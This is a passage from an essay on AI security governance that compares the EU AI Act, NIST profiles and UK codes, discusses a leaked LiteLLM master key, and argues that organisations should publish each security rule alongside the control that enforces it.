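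In addition to a written policy, the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation that describes the system's security measures and includes signed, dated test reports. The system must record events automatically while it runs, and the developer must monitor it after sale. However, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, developers assess their own compliance before launch, without an outside inspector.

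| Document | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Outcomes, with evidence left to the organisation |
| NIST's control overlays | The underlying catalogue binds federal agencies | Specific controls, which assessors can test |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract requires them | Documents and some testing |
| Joint supply-chain guidance | Advisory | Specific measures, with no proof |
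| EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Documents, test reports, logs and monitoring |

None of these would clearly have obliged LiteLLM to try its old master key. A gateway is neither a general-purpose model nor, by itself, a high-risk system. The parental-leave chatbot probably isn't high-risk either, as long as it only looks up the rules and doesn't help decide who gets promoted or dismissed. The Cyber Resilience Act, another European law, is aimed at software products in general and may matter more to such companies, but its main duties don't begin until December 2027.

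Legally binding rules don't always demand strong evidence of compliance. A federal agency's assessor might try to log in with a revoked key under a NIST control, while a company under the AI Act might rely on its own test report. An AI supplier's customers can get some of the benefit of both legal force and strong evidence by writing the test into the contract. A document would easily satisfy a clause requiring a key-management policy, but not one requiring the supplier to show within 24 hours that an exposed key no longer works.

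### Do policies have to come first?

Policy writers reasonably argue that an engineer has to know what a control should enforce before building it. Somebody has to decide whether a leaked key justifies stopping payroll, and an engineer who makes that decision alone may be punished for it. With a written rule, the engineer has permission in advance. Auditors also have a standard to measure against, and a new organisation has time to agree on what it wants before it buys tools.

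This is right about difficult cases, but it is a poor excuse in easy ones. LiteLLM's staff did not need a longer policy to know that a public master key was dangerous, and they decided to revoke it soon after the leak. GitHub's automatic scanning protects many developers whose employers have no written policy on keys. Where a safe default takes almost no effort, an organization can introduce the control before it writes the policy.

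Even when a policy has to be written before its controls are built, that doesn't justify a long delay between them. If a company writes 40 rules in January and builds controls for two of them each month, the last rules will go unenforced until the autumn of the following year. Employees and customers who read the policy in the meantime may believe all 40 are in force. If the company instead publishes each rule together with its control and first test result, the policy will be shorter until the work is finished, but people can rely on it. The same applies to AI developers' published security promises, which outsiders can read in full even though they can see few of the tests.

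A company sometimes has to state a rule before it has a control to enforce it, perhaps because a law requires it. It can then record next to the rule that nothing enforces it yet, who has accepted the risk, and when that acceptance ends. If nobody renews the acceptance by that date, the system concerned should lose its access automatically. An experimental agent platform with an owner's token would have been a good first system to apply this to.
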